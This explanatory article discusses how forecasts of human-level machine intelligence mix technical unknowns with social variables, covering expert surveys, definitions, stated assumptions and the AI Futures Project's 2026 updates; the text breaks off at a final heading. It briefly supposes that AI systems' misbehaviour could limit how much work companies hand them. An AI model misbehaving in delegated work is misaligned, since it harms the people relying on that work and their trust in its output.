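# Separating technical unknowns from social variables in forecasts of human-level machine intelligence

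## Technical unknowns and social variables in a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, most often the level at which machines can do nearly everything people do. Governments, companies and safety researchers use such forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare. The date depends both on how hard the engineering is and on what people do, which includes how much they spend, how many of them work on the problem, and whether governments restrict the work or agree with one another to slow it down. Anyone who names a single year combines these two factors, and a listener cannot separate them without asking.

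Careful forecasters give the probability that the event will have happened by each year, instead of a single date. These probabilities form a curve that climbs from near zero towards the chance the forecaster gives the event of ever happening. The median is the year in which the curve passes 50%. If a forecaster gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, her median is 2045, and she leaves a 20% chance that the event comes after 2100 or never. A forecaster who gives the event only a 40% chance of ever happening has no median, because the curve never reaches 50%.

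A forecast's median year can differ from its most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the probability distributions for such forecasts have a long tail of later years, each with a little probability.

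Surveys build their probability curves from very few points. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability per milestone, and the team fitted a smooth curve to the three points, then averaged the curves. Half the respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their combined forecast gave human-level performance a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their forecast reached 50% in 17 years. So the question format alone can double a survey's median, apart from any disagreement about engineering or politics.

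### HLMI, AGI and transformative AI

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means AI that can do essentially every task at least as well as human workers. Some surveys read the H as "high-level" and add a condition on price. Grace and colleagues, for instance, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older, less demanding definition, from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, required only that AI could do most professions at the level of a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, uses this older definition. The two are easy to confuse, and at one point the review attaches the older wording to results that Grace and colleagues got with the newer one.

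Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most definitions require less breadth than HLMI. RAND (2025), in a study of Europe's readiness, used the term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of specialists and skilled forecasters, uses a more exact definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine that drafted excellent contracts but could not wire a house might meet this definition without qualifying as HLMI.

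Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, by Convergence Analysis, uses the term for AI capable of changing society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition requires only the capability, and the change itself would come only with wide adoption. Sarma and colleagues note that other forecasters look for a measurable effect, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Growth depends on whether firms adopt the technology and whether laws let them. Similarly, a definition with a price condition depends on wages and the cost of electricity. Some social variables can therefore enter a forecast through its definition, before the forecaster addresses politics.

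### Where the line runs

A technical unknown is a fact about what it takes to build human-level machine intelligence, and votes and budgets don't change it. A social variable is something people decide that changes the speed of development, such as spending, regulation or a treaty. A rough test is whether the quantity would change if every parliament and company board decided the other way.

The amount of computation a human-level system requires is a technical unknown. "Compute" is an informal term for both the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI and the amount of calculation this hardware performs. Better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of calculation, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer doubles its chips and its researchers find a method that reaches the same performance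 with a third of the calculation, effective compute rises sixfold. Nobody knows how much effective compute human-level performance requires, and no legislature can change that amount. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would be a social variable, because it would change how soon developers reached the required amount but not the amount itself.

Many of the factors forecasters argue about are harder to classify as technical or social. Sarma and colleagues list five possible causes of another "AI winter", a period in which research slows down: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulatory intervention. The first is technical, and the last three are social. A compute bottleneck could be either, depending on whether the problem is making the chips or paying for them.

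Algorithmic progress also mixes technical and social factors, but for a different reason. How fast methods improve depends on what there is to find, which is a fact about the problem, and on how many people funders pay to look for it. As a simplification, a year's progress is the number of researchers times the average progress each one makes. Budgets and visa rules determine the number of researchers. Average progress falls if the easy ideas run out, and more funding can't replace them. Observers see only the total, so a disappointing year could mean that easy ideas are running out or that funders have lost interest. AI complicates this further as it takes over research tasks, because a company can then buy research labour by buying compute.

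To estimate how much each of five inputs contributed to progress, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine the previous decade with half as much of each: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, effort on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least, though still substantially. These answers are weak evidence because they varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected some had misread the question. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers produce the algorithms, so adding up the five effects would not give the share of progress due to social variables.

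Questions about training data are easier to sort into technical and social ones. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The size of that stock at any given moment is a fact, and whether machine-generated text can replace it is a technical unknown. Whether courts allow developers to train on copyrighted books is a social variable.

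An energy shortage is partly technical and partly social because permits and physics can both delay the same project. Suppose a data centre needs a permit that takes three years and turbines that take four, and the developer can pursue both at once. The centre opens after four years, and abolishing the permit would not open it sooner. If the permit took six years, abolishing it would save two. Whether the shortage counts as technical or social therefore depends on which constraint sets the opening date, and this can change with the forecast's horizon. The supply of turbines is close to a physical limit over two years, but over ten, manufacturers can build new factories if somebody pays them to, so the shortage becomes largely a question of money. The energy a given chip uses for a given calculation is a technical matter over any horizon.

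### Two forecasters with one median

Two imaginary forecasters, Marta and Henrik, both put the median for HLMI at 2045. Marta thinks the engineering is hard and that even an unrestricted effort would probably take until 2043. She expects regulation to add about two years. Henrik thinks the engineering is fairly easy and would expect HLMI by 2031 if nobody interfered, but he is convinced that strict government rules will delay it by 14 years.

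| | Marta | Henrik |
|---|---|---|
| Median if nobody slows development | 2043 | 2031 |
| Delay expected from regulation | 2 years | 14 years |
| Median forecast | 2045 | 2045 |
| Median after news that regulation will not happen | 2043 | 2031 |
| Median after proof that the engineering is as easy as Henrik thinks | 2033 | 2045 |

(The delays here are fixed numbers, which shift a median by exactly their own length. With uncertain delays a forecaster has to combine the whole curves.)

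Laboratory results would change Marta's forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and checking whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Success would weaken her main reason for a late date, while a stall despite far more compute would give her grounds to move the date later still. Evidence of this sort came in November 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, gave much earlier dates than before and named the METR estimate as the largest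 single reason.

Henrik could read the same estimate and hardly change his number, since he never doubted the engineering. He would revise it if a bill were defeated, the government changed or treaty talks collapsed. Good technical news could even push his date later, if a startling demonstration frightened governments into stricter rules than he had assumed. The two halves of his forecast would then no longer be independent, and the table would be too simple to represent it.

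A minister can use Marta's 2045 as a rough planning date because it depends little on what the minister does, but Henrik's is largely a prediction about what ministers will do. If a minister hears Henrik's forecast, concludes that there is no hurry and shelves the bill, then by his own reasoning the date becomes 2031, and the forecast will have helped cause its own 14-year error. Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the expected date moves under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

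Knowing whether a number rests on technical or social assumptions also helps in deciding whom to believe. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence its course. An AI researcher's view of Marta's 2043 deserves some weight, but a specialist in legislation or arms control probably knows more about Henrik's 14 years of regulation.

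Not everyone needs to separate technical unknowns from social variables. A person choosing a pension needs only the combined curve, because nothing they do will shift it. There is also a case for worrying less about dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the decisive events will not come in 2027, or if it fails should they come later. That is sound advice about preparation, but it does not help a government decide whether to slow development, because in making that decision the government is partly choosing the date. People who agree on a date can also disagree on policy. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from Planned Obsolescence, observes that even people relatively sceptical of catastrophic risk now often expect AGI within ten years or five, but still differ widely from the worried on what to do about it.

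In late 2026, published forecasts range from the next year or so to the middle of the century. Lifland and colleagues are at the early end, and they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of their update but is less sure of so early a date, and he adds that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timeline. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is at the late end, and its organisers collected the answers in April and May, months before the METR estimate. The recent record counts somewhat against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and he himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress.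 This finding concerns the pace of the technology, and it would influence Marta more than Henrik. It also doesn't explain the whole spread, because these forecasters are not all predicting the same event.

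## Choosing the event: possible, built or in use

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has the knowledge and equipment in 2031 to produce, within a year, an AI that can do everything an accountant does, but no laboratory builds one until 2033. Running it costs more than an accountant's salary until 2035. Half of all firms use it by 2041, after the tax authorities agree to accept its signature. In 2048 economists can see its effect in the productivity figures. Five forecasters could each correctly give a different one of these years as the date of "the AI accountant".

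Each later date depends on more people's decisions. The 2033 date depends on one company deciding to go ahead, and the 2035 date also depends on wages and energy prices. The 2041 date also depends on the decisions of managers, customers and regulators, and the 2048 date on how quickly firms reorganise around the machine. A forecaster who wants mainly the technical part of the answer should therefore choose an early event. That choice excludes only the social variables that operate after the invention. Even the 2031 date is not purely technical, because more funding for the field would have brought it forward.

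### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about nearly the earliest event a forecaster could choose, the point at which HLMI becomes feasible. After defining HLMI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For 39 narrower tasks in the same questionnaire, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. If respondents applied the same definition to HLMI, then HLMI could count as having arrived before anyone had built such a machine.

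The definition still requires machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers, as well as better. So the event in these surveys is that HLMI is possible and affordable, whether or not anyone has built it.

In the autumn of 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. The team put the HLMI question to a random subset and received 1,714 answers. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's answers. One number sets the curve's shape, for instance whether it climbs at once or stays nearly flat for some years first, and the other stretches it along the calendar. The average of these curves reached a probability of 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

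A year earlier, the answers to the same question were 2029 and 2060. The 50% date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year (from 2061) between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but this made no notable difference to the answers.

These dates come from answers given in 2023, although the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* did not publish the survey until October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). That same month, Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that she had run a fourth survey in 2024 and that its results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog had not posted them by May 2026. People who cite 2047 as the current view of AI researchers are citing what researchers thought a few months after GPT-4 was released.

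### The gap between tasks and occupations

Another 774 respondents, also chosen at random, answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. Grace and colleagues defined "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They again told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 50% date was 2116.

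| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is odd, because an occupation seems to be either a complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap has appeared in all three surveys, so chance differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

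One explanation is that some respondents included adoption in their forecasts despite the instruction. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which people have lost their jobs, and some respondents may have forecast when that would happen. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility based on their experience of testing the questions. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in a review that was mostly drafted by language models and checked by people. They write that the occupations estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the question. But adoption would have to be extraordinarily slow to explain the whole gap, with employers still paying people for about seven decades after machines could do any job better for less money. In American manufacturing, the standard example of slow adoption, productivity gains lagged the first use of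 electricity by two to four decades.

Respondents may also have understood "task" narrowly, as a piece of work with clear instructions and a clear end. An occupation includes vaguer duties, such as noticing that the instructions are wrong. One sign of this narrow reading is that respondents put the 50% date for solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 2050, three years after the date for every task. Mostly different people answered the two questions, so few individuals necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group as a whole can't have taken "every task" literally. Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform society quickly, gives a reason to expect a gap between tasks and occupations. He predicts that AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and that humans will keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential.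 If respondents had something like this in mind, much of the gap reflects a technical belief about the hardest parts of jobs.

A third possibility is that respondents thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, in which case the gap would reflect their expectations about robots. The survey only weakly supports this. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents named one that they expected to be among the last automated, and the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers.

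The lead-in to the "all occupations" question may have made its dates later. Respondents had just dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be automated even later. Anyone with such a job in mind will probably give a later date for "all occupations". The tasks question had no such lead-in, and only it told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, which could also have made its dates earlier.

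The size of the gap also depends on the curve fitting. Half the respondents gave probabilities for only 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them every date after 2073 is an extrapolation. Suppose Ines answers 7%, 13% and 30%, while Paul answers 2%, 7% and 30%. The gamma curve that fits Ines's answers reaches 50% after about 97 years, and the one that fits Paul's reaches it after about 76. Ines's median is 21 years later even though she gives higher probabilities for the first two dates, because a curve that starts higher and still reaches only 30% after 50 years climbs more slowly.

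A gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks the event may never happen. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to an earlier survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and they warn against trusting its far end for this reason. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski points out that fitting and combining the curves both take judgement. The date 2116 is best read as "well after 2073". But extrapolation can't have created the gap, because the 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, differ too.

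The narrow reading of "task" and the effect of the examples seem the most likely main causes of the gap between 2047 and 2116, but nobody has run an experiment that would settle it, such as asking both questions after the same examples. Until somebody does, forecasters can't assume that the gap is the time adoption takes.

### Possible, existing or for sale

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when "human-level" machine intelligence would exist, defined as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts one because it leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks and has no price condition, but it is harder in one respect because the system has to exist.

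The 289 respondents put the 50% date at 2060. When the team reanalysed the 2016 AI Impacts answers with the same method, the stricter definition gave 2058, so the easier definition had not produced an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had taken part in 2016 to answer the strict wording again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Comparing the two 2019 dates, 2060 and 2076, therefore suggests that the stricter wording adds 16 years, but this compares newly recruited people with a group of 49, and the shift within that group was not statistically significant. Researchers don't seem to respond consistently to the details of a definition.

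Skilled forecasters may pay closer attention to how the event is defined. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, estimated long-range risks. They gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a later survey, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or would have a comparably profound effect. The later deadline should have raised the figure, so the more demanding event must account for much of the drop. Two figures are not enough to show how much of the drop comes from requiring low cost and how much from requiring full substitution.

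If the system must be on sale, the forecast depends partly on the developer's business decisions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to be commercially available and limits its price. A system that a company kept for its own researchers would not qualify, and neither would one that the company's government forbade it to sell. The question also depends on opinion, since it resolves only when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists.

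The panel's expert median, 2050, is conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. With the other 20% put back, the forecast reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point lies between the conditional median of 2050 and the 75% date of 2065, so the ordinary median is around 2057. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all.)

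The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same label, HLMI, for a different event, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. Participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030. They are a different and probably more bullish group than the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 can't be used to measure the difficulty of robotics or a change of mind.

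The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave possibility and use separate probabilities in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave 65% to his first premise, that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems that have certain advanced abilities and that make and carry out plans. If that premise is true, he gave an 80% probability to the next one, that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. The probability of both is therefore 52%. A reader who expects liability law to weaken the incentives can lower the 80% without changing the 65%, which is impossible with a single probability that advanced AI will be "here" by 2070. The first premise still includes one social variable, because financial feasibility depends on how much money somebody has to spend.

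### From a demonstration to a changed economy

Sarma and colleagues divide the later part of the sequence into three stages. A capability exists when the first system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when people have built it into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable at scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct. Safety measures have to track capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used, while labour and education policy can wait for economic evidence.

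How long the stages take is disputed. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, spreading far faster than electricity or the personal computer did. But signing up is easier than reorganising a firm, and Danish labour-market research found almost no economy-wide effect through early 2024. That evidence is old, and it is consistent either with slow adoption or with firms making the preparations that precede a large gain.

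Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the technology. Two of them had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI should be thought of like electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative but still "normal". In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients would not get the drugs much sooner because regulation and safety risks make clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as fixed and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, which makes the length of the delay a social variable.

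The main reply is that the most important use of AI may need hardly any adoption. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up a common view among people who work on AI safety, that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, progress will speed up sharply, and systems far more capable than any human will follow. Only the developer has to use the AI for this to begin, so the next system would arrive just as soon even if hospitals, courts and tax offices all refused to use it. On this view, a forecaster who waits for AI to show up in the productivity figures is waiting for something that happens after the decisive event.

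Kapoor and colleagues accept that this possibility deserves study and have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan adds that the developer has bottlenecks too. He writes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear whether users are better off. He therefore expects that delegating research tasks to AI will not by itself make research much faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This counts somewhat against Narayanan's view because the estimate concerns progress and not just delegated tasks, but a doubling is still far from the explosive growth that Williams describes.

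This part of the dispute is mainly technical, because it depends far more on whether AI can do the ill-defined parts of research than on how fast hospitals buy software. Slow adoption in the wider economy is good evidence that economic change will come late, but very weak evidence about when AI research will be automated.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates these stages separately. The post gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It defines the time from that point until AI actually does half of knowledge work as the "diffusion gap", and gives a 50% chance that the gap is shorter than ten years and a 25% chance that it is shorter than three. It attributes much of the chance of a gap longer than three years, and almost all the chance of one longer than ten, to regulation. Its median estimate for the time from the same starting point to AI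 smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is only four years. The blogger therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before AI does half of knowledge work. These are one person's guesses, but because they are separate, a critic can dispute the ten-year estimate and still accept the 2034 one.

### Checking a question for adoption

A question's wording excludes adoption if the event could still happen even if the developer kept the finished system locked in its own building and let nobody outside buy or use it. Similar tests work for other social variables. If the event could still happen even if several labs were able to build the system within a year and all declined, it doesn't depend on anyone's decision to build. If halving wages could undo the event, it depends on a price.

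| Event | Can it happen if nobody outside may use the system? | Can it happen if nobody builds the system? | Does it depend on prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (Grace and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every occupation (Grace and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI is possible and financially feasible (Carlsmith) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over 90% of economically relevant tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
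| A capability exists (Sarma and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| AGI is on sale (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*) | No | No | Yes |
| AI does half of knowledge work (Astral Codex Ten) | No | No | Yes |

The check covers only the wording of a question, which respondents may misread. The occupations question passes, but adoption may still account for part of its 69 extra years. A survey team could test this by asking each respondent for two dates, one for when machines could do every job and one for when they will be doing most of them. Respondents who gave the same year twice would either expect instant adoption or have missed the distinction, and the team could ask a follow-up question to find out which.

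## Stating what the forecast assumes about society

A forecast of when HLMI will become feasible leaves out slow adoption, but decisions and accidents before the invention can still affect the date. Investors can withdraw, a war can cut off the supply of chips, and a government can forbid the work. The chance of each is hard to estimate, so many forecasters publish probabilities that assume no such event will happen. An event that makes this assumption false is a breach. After a breach, nobody can fairly count the forecast as a failure, so readers should check which events would qualify as breaches.

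### Four assumptions and what would breach them

Before the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A nuclear war would violate this assumption, but a law against large AI training runs probably would not, because it concerns science as a whole and physicists and biologists would carry on as before. If respondents took the words literally, those who expected such a law had to allow for it in their dates, and the survey's 50% date of 2047 already includes some delay from regulation, though nobody asked them how much.

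Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations. In 2037, halfway between the 10% and 50% dates for tasks, the forecast probability is roughly 30% for tasks but only 10% for occupations. For disruption to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe there is about a two-in-three chance that some disaster will derail science by 2037.

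In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI from the amount of computation it might require. Her model left out any "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". An exogenous event is one that comes from outside, and it would have to halt progress to qualify, so a recession that only slowed research would not count. Regulation is harder to classify, because a ban demanded by voters frightened of AI would come from outside the laboratories but be caused by progress inside them. A forecaster may also leave an event out of a model because she thinks it unlikely to matter, which is different from assuming that it won't happen.

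The AI Futures Project has used the other two wordings. Its August 2026 forecasts assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", and its November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, the August wording is already false, because development could go faster if rival companies pooled their chips and governments spent on AI as they spend on wars. The group presumably means something weaker, since the example it gives is governments not intervening to slow AI. Its model also relies on trends in computing power, which depend on what investors will pay for.

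| Would this breach the assumption? | No major disruption to science (Grace and colleagues) | No outside event halts AI research (Cotra, 2020) | As fast as is technically feasible (August 2026) | No substantial deliberate slowdown (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Only if it cripples science generally | Only if AI research stops | Yes, read literally | No |
| War | Yes, if it is large | Only if AI research stops | Yes, if it slows the leading developer | No, unless one side attacks data centres to stop AI |
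| Export control on chips | No | No, unless AI research stops | Yes, if it slows the leading developer | Yes, if it slows the leading developer substantially |
| Chip shortage | No | Only if AI research stops | Not if factories can't make more; yes if nobody paid for enough factories | No |
| Voluntary six-week delay | No | No | Yes | Probably not |

The entry in the export control row depends on whether American or Chinese developers are ahead. An American rule against selling advanced chips to China is deliberate and may slow Chinese developers a great deal. But if an American company would have reached the milestone first, the rule doesn't delay it, and might bring it forward by leaving more chips for American buyers.

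*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This breaches the August wording, as any voluntary delay would. Whether it breaches the November wording depends on how "substantial" is measured. Six weeks is a noticeable part of the 13 months left before 2028. Measured by its effect, however, the delay is trivial, because the company's research continues in the meantime and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a modelled median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days.

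The November wording excludes fewer of these events than the August wording because it concerns deliberate slowdowns of AI. Recessions, wars and chip shortages are not deliberate, so the forecasters have to allow for them in their probabilities. Such events could change a forecast a great deal. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what happens to time horizons if spending on compute grows more slowly. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the paper's model their growth is proportional. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, the model has AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arriving seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

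Nobody in that scenario decides to slow AI down, so all seven years are consistent with a forecast that assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The seven-year figure may well be too high, because the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more computing power. The evidence from Anthropic in 2026 makes that exclusion harder to defend.

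### How the AI Futures Project changed its assumption

In an appendix to its August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project admits that its earlier forecasts had not made clear whether the dates were for when milestones would actually appear or for when they would appear if nothing held development back. Its supplementary documents implied that the dates had been adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. After discussing it, they chose to forecast development at full speed, because they considered this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. They then edited the documents to match.

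This correction was useful, but it makes the group's older numbers hard to interpret. An author who had been allowing for regulation would have to move his dates earlier when he adopted the new condition, even if he had learned nothing new about AI. The same update charts the group's AGI forecasts back to 2021, and a reader can't tell how much of any movement on that chart comes from the change in condition.

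The August forecasts were for Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

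All three authors assume full speed, so their disagreement can't be about whether governments will intervene. Lifland gives later dates because the model may have unnoticed flaws and because a shortage of data may hold AI back. Halstead worries, among other things, that AI systems' poor judgement and misbehaviour will limit how much work companies can hand over to them. A reader who saw only the medians might have guessed that Lifland expected more regulation.

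Even so, some social variables remain. One of the three methods the group combined treats the leading AI company's revenue as a sign of how close Automated Coder is, and revenue depends on customers' budgets and how readily they adopt the product. The group gave this method less weight than its preferred one, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is less clear what level of revenue would correspond to Automated Coder.

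In November the same group forecast two later milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues now all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

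### The evidence behind the November forecasts

The change came mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

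Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a far larger increase in research labour. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If AI improves only the algorithms, their progress has to more than double for the total to double, and Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Algorithmic progress requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on trend, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

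Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers need those reasons to separate the technical part of the acceleration from the part due to spending.

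METR had found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more compute for experiments probably explains some of it. If he is right, the fast pace depends partly on investors continuing to pay for data centres, which the November assumption doesn't guarantee.

Tadepalli also points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, not the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect that step to take a long time often argue that it will require data from fields outside AI research. METR's findings don't weaken that argument, so the 35 to 65% for TED-AI has weaker support than the 2027 date for SAR. The data could also be missing for social reasons, such as a hospital refusing to share its records. The hospital isn't deliberately slowing AI, so the November forecast has to allow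 for its refusal.

Lifland and colleagues checked the SAR date in several ways:

- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty.
- Self-reported gains in research labour, extrapolated exponentially, point to mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI has automated point to late 2027.
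- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. The date moves later when the runs also have to match an estimate of how small AI's contribution was in May.

These results agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look because most rely on the same company's recent acceleration. The simple extrapolations also make no allowance for a financial crisis or a war. The adjustments made by judgement may have included that allowance. If they did not, the forecast assumes that nothing interrupts development, which is a much stronger assumption than the stated one.

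### If regulation delays AI by 20 years

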